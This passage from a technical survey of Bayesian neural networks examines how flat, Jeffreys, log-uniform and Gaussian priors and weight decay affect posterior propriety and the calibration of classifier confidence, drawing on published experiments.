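| Jeffreys | proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.13 |
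| Flat over the logit | proportional to $1/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$ | improper, with infinite mass near 0 and 1 |
| Log-uniform over the logit | has an extra spike at $p = 0.5$ | improper, with infinite mass near 0, 0.5 and 1 |

Weights act on logits, so a flat prior over weights resembles the third row much more than the first.

### Lee's flat prior for small networks

Herbert Lee made the fullest case for a flat prior in *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* (2003). A prior should express what one knows about a parameter, and Lee argues that one usually knows nothing about the weights of a network, because they have no separate meaning. The argument concerns a regression network with one layer of $k$ hidden units:

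$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j\, \Psi(\gamma_j^{\top} x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $\gamma$ are the weights into the hidden units, the $\beta$ are the weights out of them, and $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

With one input and one hidden unit, the weights are easy to interpret. In Lee's example, $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$, $\gamma_0 = -6$ and $\gamma_1 = 10$ give a curve that climbs from 1 to 3 and is halfway up at $x = 0.6$. With two hidden units, the weights can already be hard to interpret. Lee fitted a two-unit network to measurements of head acceleration in motorcycle crashes. The units had almost the same centre and slope, and their outputs were about a hundred times larger than the data. The good fit came from the small difference between these outputs. A prior that favoured weights on the scale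 of the data would have ruled out this fit, and Lee expects that even a little shrinkage usually would.

Lee's prior is therefore

$$\pi(\beta, \gamma, \sigma_\varepsilon^2) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

One non-informative prior is flat over every weight and over the logarithm of the noise variance. Under this prior, the most probable weights are the ordinary least-squares fit.

In linear regression, this prior gives a proper posterior as long as there are enough data points. In a network, the posterior can be improper for two reasons. If two hidden units produce the same outputs on all the training data, raising the output weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount, however large, leaves the fit unchanged. Also, as a single hidden unit's incoming weights grow, its curve can turn into a step between two neighbouring data points, and making the step steeper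 changes nothing further. The likelihood then levels off at a positive constant over an infinite region, so its integral is infinite.

Lee restricts the prior in two ways and proves that the resulting posterior is proper. Let $Z$ be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs on the training data. The determinant of $Z^{\top}Z$ must exceed a small constant $C_n$, which keeps the hidden units from duplicating one another, and every weight must be smaller in absolute value than a large constant $D_n$. Lee sets $C_n = 0.0001$ and $D_n = 100{,}000$. In theory, $C_n$ can shrink and $D_n$ can grow with the number of examples, so the restricted prior approaches the original one.

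Lee considers the exact bounds unimportant for the fit, because $\Psi$ is numerically 1 for any input above 40. That is reasonable for hidden units in regression. But the bounds make the prior on each weight nearly uniform from $-100{,}000$ to $100{,}000$. About 90 per cent of its probability is on weights larger than 10,000 in magnitude, so a hidden unit drawn from this prior is practically always a step function.

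With the hidden-unit weights $\gamma$ fixed at their current values, the problem is ordinary linear regression, so the sampler draws the noise variance from an inverse-gamma distribution and then the output weights from a Gaussian centred on the least-squares fit. Next it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the incoming weights of one hidden unit at a time. It rejects any proposal that violates a restriction and accepts the others with probability $\min(1, r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the new posterior density to the old. Lee recommends tuning the 0.05 so that about 40 per cent of proposals are accepted.

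Lee compared this method on five data sets with networks that use Neal's hierarchical prior, in which Gaussian priors on the weights have widths that are themselves uncertain:

| Data | Hidden units in Lee's network | Test error, flat prior | Test error, hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (simulated) | 6 | 0.00501 | 0.00549 |
| Age of abalone | 2 | 3.93 | 3.89 |
| California house prices | 4 | $3.65 \times 10^9$ | $6.10 \times 10^9$ |
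| Diabetes | 1 | 19.6% | 20.2% |
| Loan applications | 2 | 31% | 29% |

The first three rows give mean squared errors and the last two give the share of wrong classifications. Because of noise in the simulation, the best possible error for the robot arm is 0.005. The flat prior nearly reaches it, but another Bayesian method scored 0.00502, and a gap this small is not meaningful with only 200 test cases. On the diabetes data, the flat prior misclassified 65 of 332 patients (19.6 per cent), against 67 for the hierarchical prior and 66 for plain logistic regression. Only the house-price data show a large difference in favour of the flat prior. The clearest practical gain was speed. On the abalone data, Lee's sampler ran 30,000 iterations in twelve minutes, while Neal's code took six hours for 1,000.

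These results don't show that a flat prior is safe on its own. Lee warns that it provides no shrinkage, which can make overfitting worse, and advises users to add a method for choosing the size of the network, as Lee did in the experiments. For the robot arm, Lee compared networks with two to sixteen hidden units using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra weights. The six-unit network received about 98 per cent of the posterior probability. Limiting a network to one or two hidden units is a strong assumption about the function, and it limits overfitting much as a narrower prior would elsewhere.

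Lee also reports only errors for the five comparisons, not confidence or calibration, so the results do not show whether the flat prior made the classifiers overconfident.

### Why separable data make the flat posterior improper

Classification adds a simpler way for the posterior to fail. Take one weight $w$, the prediction $p(y=1 \mid x, w) = 1/(1+e^{-xw})$ and two training points: $x = 1$ with label 1, and $x = -1$ with label 0. The weight separates them perfectly if it is positive. Each point has likelihood $s(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so the likelihood of both is $s(w)^2$, which rises towards 1 as $w$ grows. A function that approaches 1 and stays there has an infinite integral:

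$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} s(w)^2\, dw = \infty$$

Under a flat prior, there is no posterior to average over.

Cutting the prior off at $\pm K$ makes the integral finite, but the average prediction for $x = 1$ then depends on $K$. It is very nearly $(K-1.5)/(K-1)$, which for the same two observations is 0.944 with $K = 10$, 0.995 with $K = 100$ and 0.999995 with Lee's bound of 100,000. The choice of bound may be harmless for a hidden unit in regression, but here it determines the confidence. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 100 gives 0.996. The Jeffreys prior, which is proper in this example, gives 0.83, and a prior that is flat over the probability gives 0.75.

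One contradictory example removes the problem. If a third point has $x = 1$ and label 0, the likelihood becomes $s(w)^2(1-s(w))$, which falls to zero as $w \to \pm\infty$ and integrates to one half. The average prediction is then 2/3, which matches the maximum-likelihood answer. Lee's diabetes and loan data also contain contradictory examples, with error rates of 20 and 31 per cent.

The single-weight argument also applies to a network large enough to classify every training image correctly. Once it does, scaling up its last layer pushes the probability of every correct label towards 1. The same is true for nearby weight settings, so the likelihood stays above a positive constant over a cone of infinite volume.

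In a ReLU network, a flat prior gives an improper posterior even if the labels contradict one another. Doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Leaving biases aside, a first-layer unit in the small fully connected MNIST network has 784 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones, so this change turns any region of weight space into one with $2^{684}$ times the volume and the same likelihoods. Repeating the change increases the volume without limit, so the posterior has infinite total mass. A sampler therefore has no distribution to converge to, and its results depend on where it starts and when it stops.

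A single network can be trained without weight decay even if the posterior is improper. On separable data the loss has no minimum, since larger weights can always lower it further, but training ends after a finite number of steps and returns some set of weights.

### The Jeffreys prior in a network

According to *A Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Sampling Jeffreys Prior* (2025), a key advantage of the Jeffreys prior over other uninformative priors is that it does not depend on the choice of parameters. The paper adds that people rarely use it for complex models because the Fisher information can be intractable and the prior's normalising constant is rarely known.

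The computation needed for the Fisher determinant grows quickly with the number of parameters. In cosmology, *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026) notes that the determinant can take a prohibitive amount of computation for just dozens of correlated parameters and can be numerically unstable. Earlier work in that field applied the Jeffreys prior only to parameters that enter the model linearly. The small fully connected MNIST network has 89,400 weights, excluding biases, so its Fisher matrix has about 8 billion entries. A sampler would have to recompute the determinant at every step, because it changes with the weights. Fortuin lists such objective priors among those that are often intractable in deep learning.

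The Jeffreys prior would fail for a ReLU network even with more computing power. Doubling the weights and bias going into a hidden unit and halving the weights going out changes no prediction, so the Fisher information is zero in at least one direction. The determinant of the Fisher matrix is therefore zero at every setting of the weights, and the formula assigns density zero to every network. To use the formula, one would first have to rewrite the network with fewer parameters.

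The logistic units in Lee's networks do not have this symmetry, and *Priors for Neural Networks* works out the formula for them. Treating all parameters together gives a prior that contains the noise precision, $1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, raised to a high power (11.5 with two inputs and six hidden units), which strongly favours low noise. Lee thinks Jeffreys would have preferred to compute the prior separately for each group of parameters and multiply the results, which removes that factor. Both versions lead to improper posteriors, because there are infinite regions where the determinant is positive and the likelihood does not fall to zero. Lee again recommends truncating the parameter space.

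Lee compared the average fitted curves from five priors on data about ozone levels through the year. The flat prior, the separately computed Jeffreys prior and Neal's prior gave curves that followed more of the variation in the data. A weight decay prior gave the smoothest curve, although Lee chose its strength only for illustration.

### The log-uniform prior in variational dropout

The log-uniform prior entered deep learning through dropout, which multiplies a layer's inputs by random noise during training. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) interprets dropout with Gaussian noise as variational inference. Multiplying inputs by noise with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$ is like drawing each weight from a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and variance $\alpha\theta^2$. This Gaussian is the approximate posterior.

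Variational inference maximises the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence, a measure of how far the approximate posterior is from the prior. Dropout training adjusts $\theta$ using the expected log-likelihood alone, so the two procedures agree only if the KL term does not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues show that the log-uniform prior is the only one with this property, and they chose it for that reason. Floating-point is also the most efficient computer format for numbers drawn from a log-uniform distribution.

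Like the flat prior, this prior can give an improper posterior, and it has an additional source of infinite mass at zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, prove that the posterior is improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w=0$ for some weight, because $1/|w|$ integrates to infinity near zero and the likelihood cannot cancel it. Ordinary classification and regression networks meet this condition. MAP estimation does not avoid the problem, because the posterior density is unbounded at zero. In their example of logistic regression with one weight and one observation, the posterior also has infinite mass in the tail, for the reason given above for separable data.

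One proposed fix truncates the prior so that $\log|w|$ is uniform between $a$ and $b$. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior then depends heavily on the chosen range. After one observation with $x=1$ and label 1, the posterior mean of the weight can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity as the range widens, depending on how fast $a$ decreases and $b$ increases. If $a = -b$, which corresponds to changing the precision of the computer's number format, the mean is about 15 for $b=5$ and about 1,100 for $b=10$.

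*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) instead replaces the log-uniform prior with a proper two-level prior. This makes the KL divergence finite, whereas it is infinite under the log-uniform prior. Hron and colleagues suggest giving up the Bayesian interpretation. They show that the variational objective is well behaved. The KL term pushes the means to be small and the variances to be large, while the likelihood favours a good fit, so the method amounts to penalised maximum likelihood. This may explain its good accuracy, but its uncertainty estimates then lack their usual meaning.

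*Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks* (Heek, 2018) gives some evidence of how the log-uniform prior affects calibration, from one experiment with a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. With this prior, the network's average confidence implied an error rate of 5.1 per cent, but the actual error was 8.8 per cent. Multiplying the prior by a Gaussian factor, which adds an L2 penalty, changed the implied error to 8.0 per cent and the actual error to 8.6 per cent. The Gaussian factor removes the infinite mass in the tails but leaves the spike at zero, so the prior remains improper.

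The comparison is weak evidence about the prior. Heek lists a halved KL term only for the run with the Gaussian factor, so the two runs may differ in more than the penalty. Heek also used an approximation to the KL term that later work found to be inaccurate. Neither case has a proper posterior, so the experiment tests a training method, not the effect of a prior on a Bayesian average.

### Vague about weights, certain about predictions

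A wide Gaussian is a proper prior, so it avoids the problems with infinite integrals. In classification, any proper prior gives a proper posterior, because the likelihood of a set of labels never exceeds 1. But a prior that is vague about the weights can still be highly informative about the predictions.

Suppose the prior on the weights gives a two-class network a logit that is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The network's confidence exceeds 0.99 when the logit is larger in size than $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. The chance of that is $2\,\bigl(1-\Phi(4.6/s)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian:

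| Standard deviation of the logit | Chance of confidence above 0.99 | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.96 | practically 1 |

With $s = 100$, almost every network drawn from the prior is certain of its answer before it has seen any data.

Large logits arise easily. In a linear classifier that adds up 100 inputs of size 1, independent weights with a standard deviation of 1 already give $s = 10$. Depth makes the effect much stronger. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the weights by $c$ therefore multiplies the signal by another factor of $c$ at each layer. With $L$ layers of weights, the logits become

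$$f(x;\, c\,w) = c^{L} f(x;\, w)$$

Multiplying the prior's standard deviation by $c$ thus multiplies every logit by $c^L$. Both small MNIST networks have three layers of weights, and max-pooling preserves the scaling, so a prior ten times wider makes the logits a thousand times larger. With biases, this holds exactly only if their prior's standard deviation is also multiplied by a different power of $c$ in each layer.

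The size of the logits in the fully connected network follows from the same reasoning. ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so on average it halves the squared signal, and each hidden layer then adds up 100 units. If every weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, a logit has standard deviation $50\,\sigma^3\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the vector of pixel values. For a typical MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1, this length is close to 10:

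| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of a logit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 500,000 |

The second row corresponds to a weight decay of 0.0005 with 50,000 examples. The standard Gaussian in the third row produces networks whose predictions are nearly always certain, even though it looks harmless as a prior on the weights.

The exact distribution of the logits is not quite Gaussian. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives it for networks of any depth and finite width without biases. Its tails grow heavier with depth and closer to Gaussian with width. The layers' variances affect it only through their product, so widening the prior on one layer has the same effect on the logits for a given input as widening it by the same factor on another.

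Averaging over networks drawn from a wide prior removes the overconfidence of the individual networks. In a two-class network, half of the draws favour one class and half the other, so the average prediction is 0.5 however wide the prior is. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) uses this point to defend wide priors. With a prior variance of 10, single draws strongly favoured one class across a whole data set, as Wenzel and colleagues had found, but the average over draws was reasonable. The paper also argues that this preference is soft, meaning that data quickly correct it.

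That defence depends on averaging and on having enough data. A uniform average does not make the prior uninformative, since it can come from networks whose predictions are all uncertain or from networks whose predictions are all certain but conflict. With $s=1$, one label moves the average only a little, because every network already gave that label a fair probability. With $s=100$, one label rules out nearly half of the networks, and almost all of the rest predict that label with certainty for that input.

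Noci and colleagues suggest choosing the spread of the outputs first and deriving the weight variances from it. They start from He's initialisation rule, which sets the weight variance to 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs. In the fully connected network, this exactly offsets the growth from adding up 100 units and gives the logits a standard deviation of about 0.5 for a typical digit. Their generalised version lets the modeller choose this standard deviation directly.

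## Does weight decay improve the calibration of a single trained network?

Weight decay usually improves calibration when a network is overconfident, as networks that fit all their training data often are. It works mainly by limiting the size of the logits. Too much decay makes a network underconfident or stops it from learning. Some networks are already underconfident at their usual settings, so they need less decay.

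### Why confidence grows without decay

Take again the classifier with one weight, $p(y=1 \mid x, w) = 1/(1+e^{-xw})$, and its two training points, $x=1$ with a positive label and $x=-1$ with a negative one. Any positive weight classifies both correctly. The mean loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, and a step of gradient descent without weight decay is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{1+e^{w}}$$

Every step increases $w$. Starting from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the confidence is 0.990 after 1,000 steps, 0.9990 after 10,000 and 0.99999 after a million. Both predictions are right from the first step, so later steps raise confidence without changing accuracy. The final confidence therefore depends on when training stops.

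A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the summed loss. The weight now settles where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \frac{w}{2\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It cannot be zero at this point, so the prior always leaves some doubt:

| Prior variance | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Weight | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
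| 100 | 0.005 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 7.84 | 0.9996 |
| flat | 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

We cannot tell from the two training points which row is best calibrated. If 90 per cent of new points at $x=1$ were positive, a prior variance of about 11 would give the right confidence, while a variance of 1 would make the classifier underconfident and a variance of 100 would make it overconfident.

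Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this growth for linear classifiers. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, then after $t$ steps of gradient descent without decay the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in favour of its correct label, and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of the weights therefore converges while their length keeps increasing. In the example above $\hat{w}=1$, so the weight grows like $\log t$.

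Scaling up the logits always lowers the loss on training data that the network classifies perfectly, but it can raise the loss on test data. Suppose every test example has a logit of size 2. Doubling the logits lowers the loss on a correct prediction from 0.13 to 0.02 and raises the loss on a wrong one from 2.13 to 4.02. The average loss goes up if more than about 5.4 per cent of the predictions are wrong.

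Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Passes through the data | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Over the last 2,000 passes the validation error hardly changed, but the validation loss rose by 17 per cent. ECE was not measured, but this pattern suggests that the predicted probabilities got worse. The theorem covers a deep network only in special cases, such as when a single layer is still training and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. In other cases it offers only a plausible explanation. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) also reports, for three deep architectures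 on CIFAR-10, that the norm grew steadily without weight decay but not with it.

Calibration on the training data does not show how well a network is calibrated on test data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent had a training ECE of zero because it classified every training image correctly and with complete confidence. On test images, its accuracy was 75 per cent and its ECE was 0.081.

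However, a model can be overconfident without fitting its training data perfectly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident even with far fewer weights than training examples. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier with only 40 per cent test accuracy was still overconfident. A perfect fit removes the limit on confidence, but ordinary estimation error raises confidence even without one.

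### ECE with and without decay

The best-known experiment is by Guo and colleagues, who trained a 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay, using only data augmentation and batch normalisation as other regularisation. The ECE fell as decay increased, well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. It rose slightly at the strongest setting, and they suspected this was because decay interfered with optimisation. They noted that the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the decay of earlier years' models, but they did not claim that low decay caused the miscalibration.

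Those networks are now old. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the ones that prompted this research, and that overconfidence is not always the main problem. The ResNet also has batch normalisation, so decay could directly limit the logits only through the few weights without normalisation, including those of the last layer. Some of the effect of decay may have come from changes to the effective learning rate.

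More recent evidence covers several kinds of network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained four architectures using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a range of decay coefficients that included zero. They chose the coefficient with the lowest NLL on validation data. These are the average test results for single networks:

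| Network and task | Weight decay | Test error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 images | 0 | 8.08% | 0.447 | 0.058 |
| | 0.00075 | 4.91% | 0.160 | 0.012 |
| Fully connected, forest cover types | 0 | 3.25% | 0.092 | 0.007 |
| | 0.000056 | 3.39% | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| Graph network, chemical compounds | 0 | 19.02% | 1.072 | 0.143 |
| | 0.00316 | 20.10% | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| Recurrent network, news topics | 0 | 12.09% | 1.085 | 0.103 |
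| | 0.000056 | 9.96% | 0.341 | 0.045 |

Weight decay at least halved the ECE in every case. A classifier that is always completely certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. Without decay, the recurrent network's ECE was 85 per cent of its error rate, so its confidence carried almost no information. Decay reduced this share to 45 per cent. The graph network without decay had an NLL of 1.07 on a two-class task, where giving each class a probability of one half would result in an NLL of 0.69.

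The fully connected network benefited least. It had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on about 465,000 examples with only 54 input features each. Its ECE was already below 0.01, and a prior has less influence on the fit with that much data.

The best coefficients differ by a factor of 56, but much of this difference comes from the different numbers of training examples. Under $\sigma^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$, they correspond to prior variances between roughly 0.03 and 0.15. This conversion is only approximate because the networks include normalisation layers and the image classifier used data augmentation.

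### Does decay cost accuracy?

The same experiments show that the answer depends on the task. Weight decay cut the errors of the image classifier by 39 per cent and those of the text classifier by 18 per cent. In the other two networks it improved calibration and slightly reduced accuracy. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also report an intermediate setting for each of those two:

| Network | Weight decay | Test error | ECE |
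|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 3.25% | 0.007 |
| | 0.000018 | 3.27% | 0.006 |
| | 0.000056 | 3.39% | 0.003 |
| Graph network | 0 | 19.02% | 0.143 |
| | 0.00274 | 19.28% | 0.051 |
| | 0.00316 | 20.10% | 0.042 |

For the graph network, most of the improvement in ECE came with the first 0.26 percentage points of extra error, and very little came with the next 0.82 points.

Later papers describe Guo and colleagues' result in opposite ways. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) cites it as evidence that weight decay can appreciably improve calibration with minimal effect on test error. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, cite it as showing that decay influences confidence, but add that changing the decay of the whole network often lowers accuracy significantly. Both descriptions can be right, because extra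 decay improves both accuracy and calibration up to the point of best accuracy, and beyond that point it improves calibration but lowers accuracy.

Much stronger decay can prevent learning. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, raised the decoupled weight decay of a ResNet from the usual 0.0001. Test likelihood and calibration improved up to 0.001, but accuracy suffered above that. At 0.003 and higher, decay overwhelmed the gradient of the loss and all the weights collapsed to zero. At 0.003 this took about 50 passes through the data. A network with zero weights gives every class the same probability, so on a balanced test set it would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

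The weight decay coefficient at which accuracy suffers also depends on the optimiser. In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025), two image classifiers trained with Adam and an L2 penalty generalised poorly when the coefficient exceeded 0.05. With AdamW, test error remained stable even at 0.5.

Theory for logistic regression also predicts that calibration is best at an intermediate penalty. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) finds that the classifier is overconfident with a weak L2 penalty and underconfident with a strong one. The penalty that minimises validation loss and the one that minimises validation error give almost the same test performance. Tuning the penalty on validation loss generally gives better calibration than using no penalty, but it can leave the classifier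 mildly underconfident when there are few examples per input dimension.

### Would rescaling the logits do the same?

If weight decay only shrinks the logits, one could instead train without it and then divide the logits by a constant, which is called temperature scaling. This doesn't change the predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same. The two approaches are equivalent in the one-weight example, because the weight only sets the scale of the logit.

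Some evidence suggests they are close in larger models too. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compares, for a linear classifier on fixed features, the penalty that minimises loss with the one that minimises error. After temperature scaling, the two penalties gave very similar calibration, with an error of around 0.1 per cent at the confidence level examined. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) makes a similar point about regularisation with soft labels, which replace the 0s and 1s in the training labels with less extreme values. This regularisation shrinks the inputs to the last layer, and dividing those inputs by a constant has nearly the same effect as dividing the logits.

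Joo and Chung found that weight decay was a poor substitute for temperature scaling. They used the size of their ResNet's logits after temperature scaling as a target, and none of the decay coefficients they tried produced logits of that size. With a coefficient of 0.001 or less, the logits stayed well above the target, and at 0.003 or more they collapsed to zero.

They then kept the usual weight decay and added penalties on the logits. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the four penalties they tried lowered the ECE from 0.140 to between 0.047 and 0.078 and raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.084 and an NLL of 1.15, while the penalties gave NLLs between 1.07 and 1.27, so the penalties were clearly better only in ECE and accuracy. The total size of the weights often increased under these penalties, which shows that small logits do not require small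 weights, so a Gaussian prior on the weights is an indirect way to control confidence.

But decay also changes which function the network learns. Rescaling the logits by a constant cannot do that, so it could not have lowered the Wide ResNet's error from 8.08 to 4.91 per cent. Fredsgaard and Schmidt applied temperature scaling to networks trained with well-chosen decay, and to ensembles trained without decay but stopped early. They did not report it for the fully trained networks without decay in the table above, so their results do not show how much of the gain in ECE rescaling alone would have achieved.

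Rescaling also fails when the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that the best temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. The same thing happens in training without decay, because larger logits always lower the loss on perfectly classified data. A classifier with a 1.2 per cent error rate has about a 30 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 100 random images. Weight decay avoids this failure because its penalty grows with the weights.

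### Less decay for underconfident graph networks

Huang and colleagues studied networks that label the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. These networks are typically underconfident. Weight decay contributes to this, because multiplying the final layer's weights $W$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step is the same as dividing the logits by $\tau = 1/(1-\eta\lambda)$, which is greater than 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, $\tau$ is only 1.00005, but the division happens at every step until the gradient of the loss balances it. At that balance, the weights for class $i$ are

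$$W_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\sum_{u \text{ in class } i}(1-s_{u,i})\,h_u \;-\; \sum_{v \text{ not in class } i}s_{v,i}\,h_v\right)$$

where the loss is a sum over training nodes, $h_u$ is the input to the final layer for node $u$, and $s_{u,i}$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$ for that node. If the network were completely certain and correct about every training node, both sums would be zero, and so would the weights. Decay therefore forces some remaining doubt, as it does in the one-weight example. Huang and colleagues prove that lowering $\lambda$ increases the average distance between the weight vectors of different classes, which makes predictions more confident.

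They tested the idea on four citation networks with two graph architectures. On the Cora data set, with 20 labelled papers per class, a standard graph network had an ECE of 0.135, which temperature scaling lowered to 0.049. Their full method reached 0.034 by combining weaker decay on the final layer with an adjustment that moves each test node's features towards the weight vector of its predicted class. Averaged across the data sets, weaker final-layer decay alone gave an ECE 24 per cent lower than temperature scaling. On Cora, changing the decay of every layer was much less effective and reduced accuracy.

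The result does not mean that graph networks generally need little decay. Without decay, the graph network that Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained on chemical compounds had an NLL above 0.69. An underconfident two-class classifier cannot have an NLL that high, so the network was overconfident. It classified whole graphs and was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while Huang and colleagues classified individual nodes and trained on at most a few dozen examples per class. The same penalty can improve or worsen calibration depending on how confident the network would be without it.

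### Small digit classifiers

Small networks are less overconfident, so weight decay has less to correct. Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but far too confident.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares two LeNets trained on MNIST with weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.1. Stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, almost eliminated the gap between training and test error, and produced much smaller weights and smoother filters. The experiment did not measure calibration, but if a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which was 0.016 with weak decay and 0.012 with strong decay.

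Underconfidence has no such limit. If strong decay lowered the second network's average confidence to 0.8 but left its accuracy at 98.8 per cent, its ECE would be at least 0.188. For an accurate digit classifier, too much decay can therefore raise ECE on ordinary test images far more than too little can.

NLL behaves differently because it depends on how little probability the network gives the correct class when it makes a confident mistake. Suppose the weakly decayed LeNet gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0001 on each of the 1.6 per cent of images it got wrong. Those images would add 0.147 to its average NLL. With a probability of 0.1 they would add only 0.037, even though the ECE could change by no more than about 0.016.

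## What does a wide or flat prior do to confidence when the whole posterior is averaged?

Widening the prior makes a single trained network more confident. It can do the same to every network in a Bayesian average, but the average can remain uncertain because the networks may predict different classes. When the model can fit all its training data and the Gaussian prior is very wide, each sampled network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the average's confidence in a class is roughly the share of networks that predict it. Accurate sampling of real networks partly supports this account. A prior that is too narrow hurts performance, a wide one hardly does, and the average tends to be underconfident.

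### From certain classifiers to a vote

Take a linear classifier without a bias, $p(y=1 \mid x, w) = s(w^\top x)$ with $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier then gives a training label the probability $s(y_i\, w^\top x_i)$. Put a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight and write $w = \sigma v$, where $v$ has a standard Gaussian distribution. The Bayesian average is

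$$p(y=1 \mid x, D) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[s(\sigma v^\top x)\,\prod_i s(\sigma y_i v^\top x_i)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\prod_i s(\sigma y_i v^\top x_i)\right]}$$

As $\sigma$ grows, each factor in the product tends to 1 if $v$ classifies that training example correctly and to 0 if it does not. The whole product therefore tends to 1 for classifiers that get every example right and to 0 for all others. The prediction for the new input, $s(\sigma v^\top x)$, also tends to 0 or 1. What remains is a proportion:

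$$p(y=1 \mid x, D) \;\to\; \Pr\!\left(v^\top x > 0 \;\middle|\; y_i v^\top x_i > 0 \text{ for all } i\right)$$

A standard Gaussian gives all directions equal probability, so this is the fraction of the error-free directions that classify the new input as positive. The limit exists only if some range of directions classifies all the training data correctly.

Suppose there are two training points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both positive. A weight vector classifies both correctly if it points anywhere between 0 and 90 degrees. Of these vectors, those between 0 and 60 degrees also classify a test point at $-30$ degrees as positive, because they are within 90 degrees of it. They make up two thirds of the range, so averaging over all error-free directions equally gives the test point a 2/3 probability of being positive.

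The MAP estimate points at 45 degrees and has two equal weights $a$, with $1/(1+e^a) = a/\sigma^2$. At a prior variance of 10,000, $a$ is 7.23. The logit of the test point is 2.65, for a confidence of 0.93:

| Prior variance | MAP estimate | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The MAP estimate and the posterior average give nearly the same confidence under the narrow prior. As the prior widens, the MAP estimate's confidence approaches 1, while the average's approaches 2/3.

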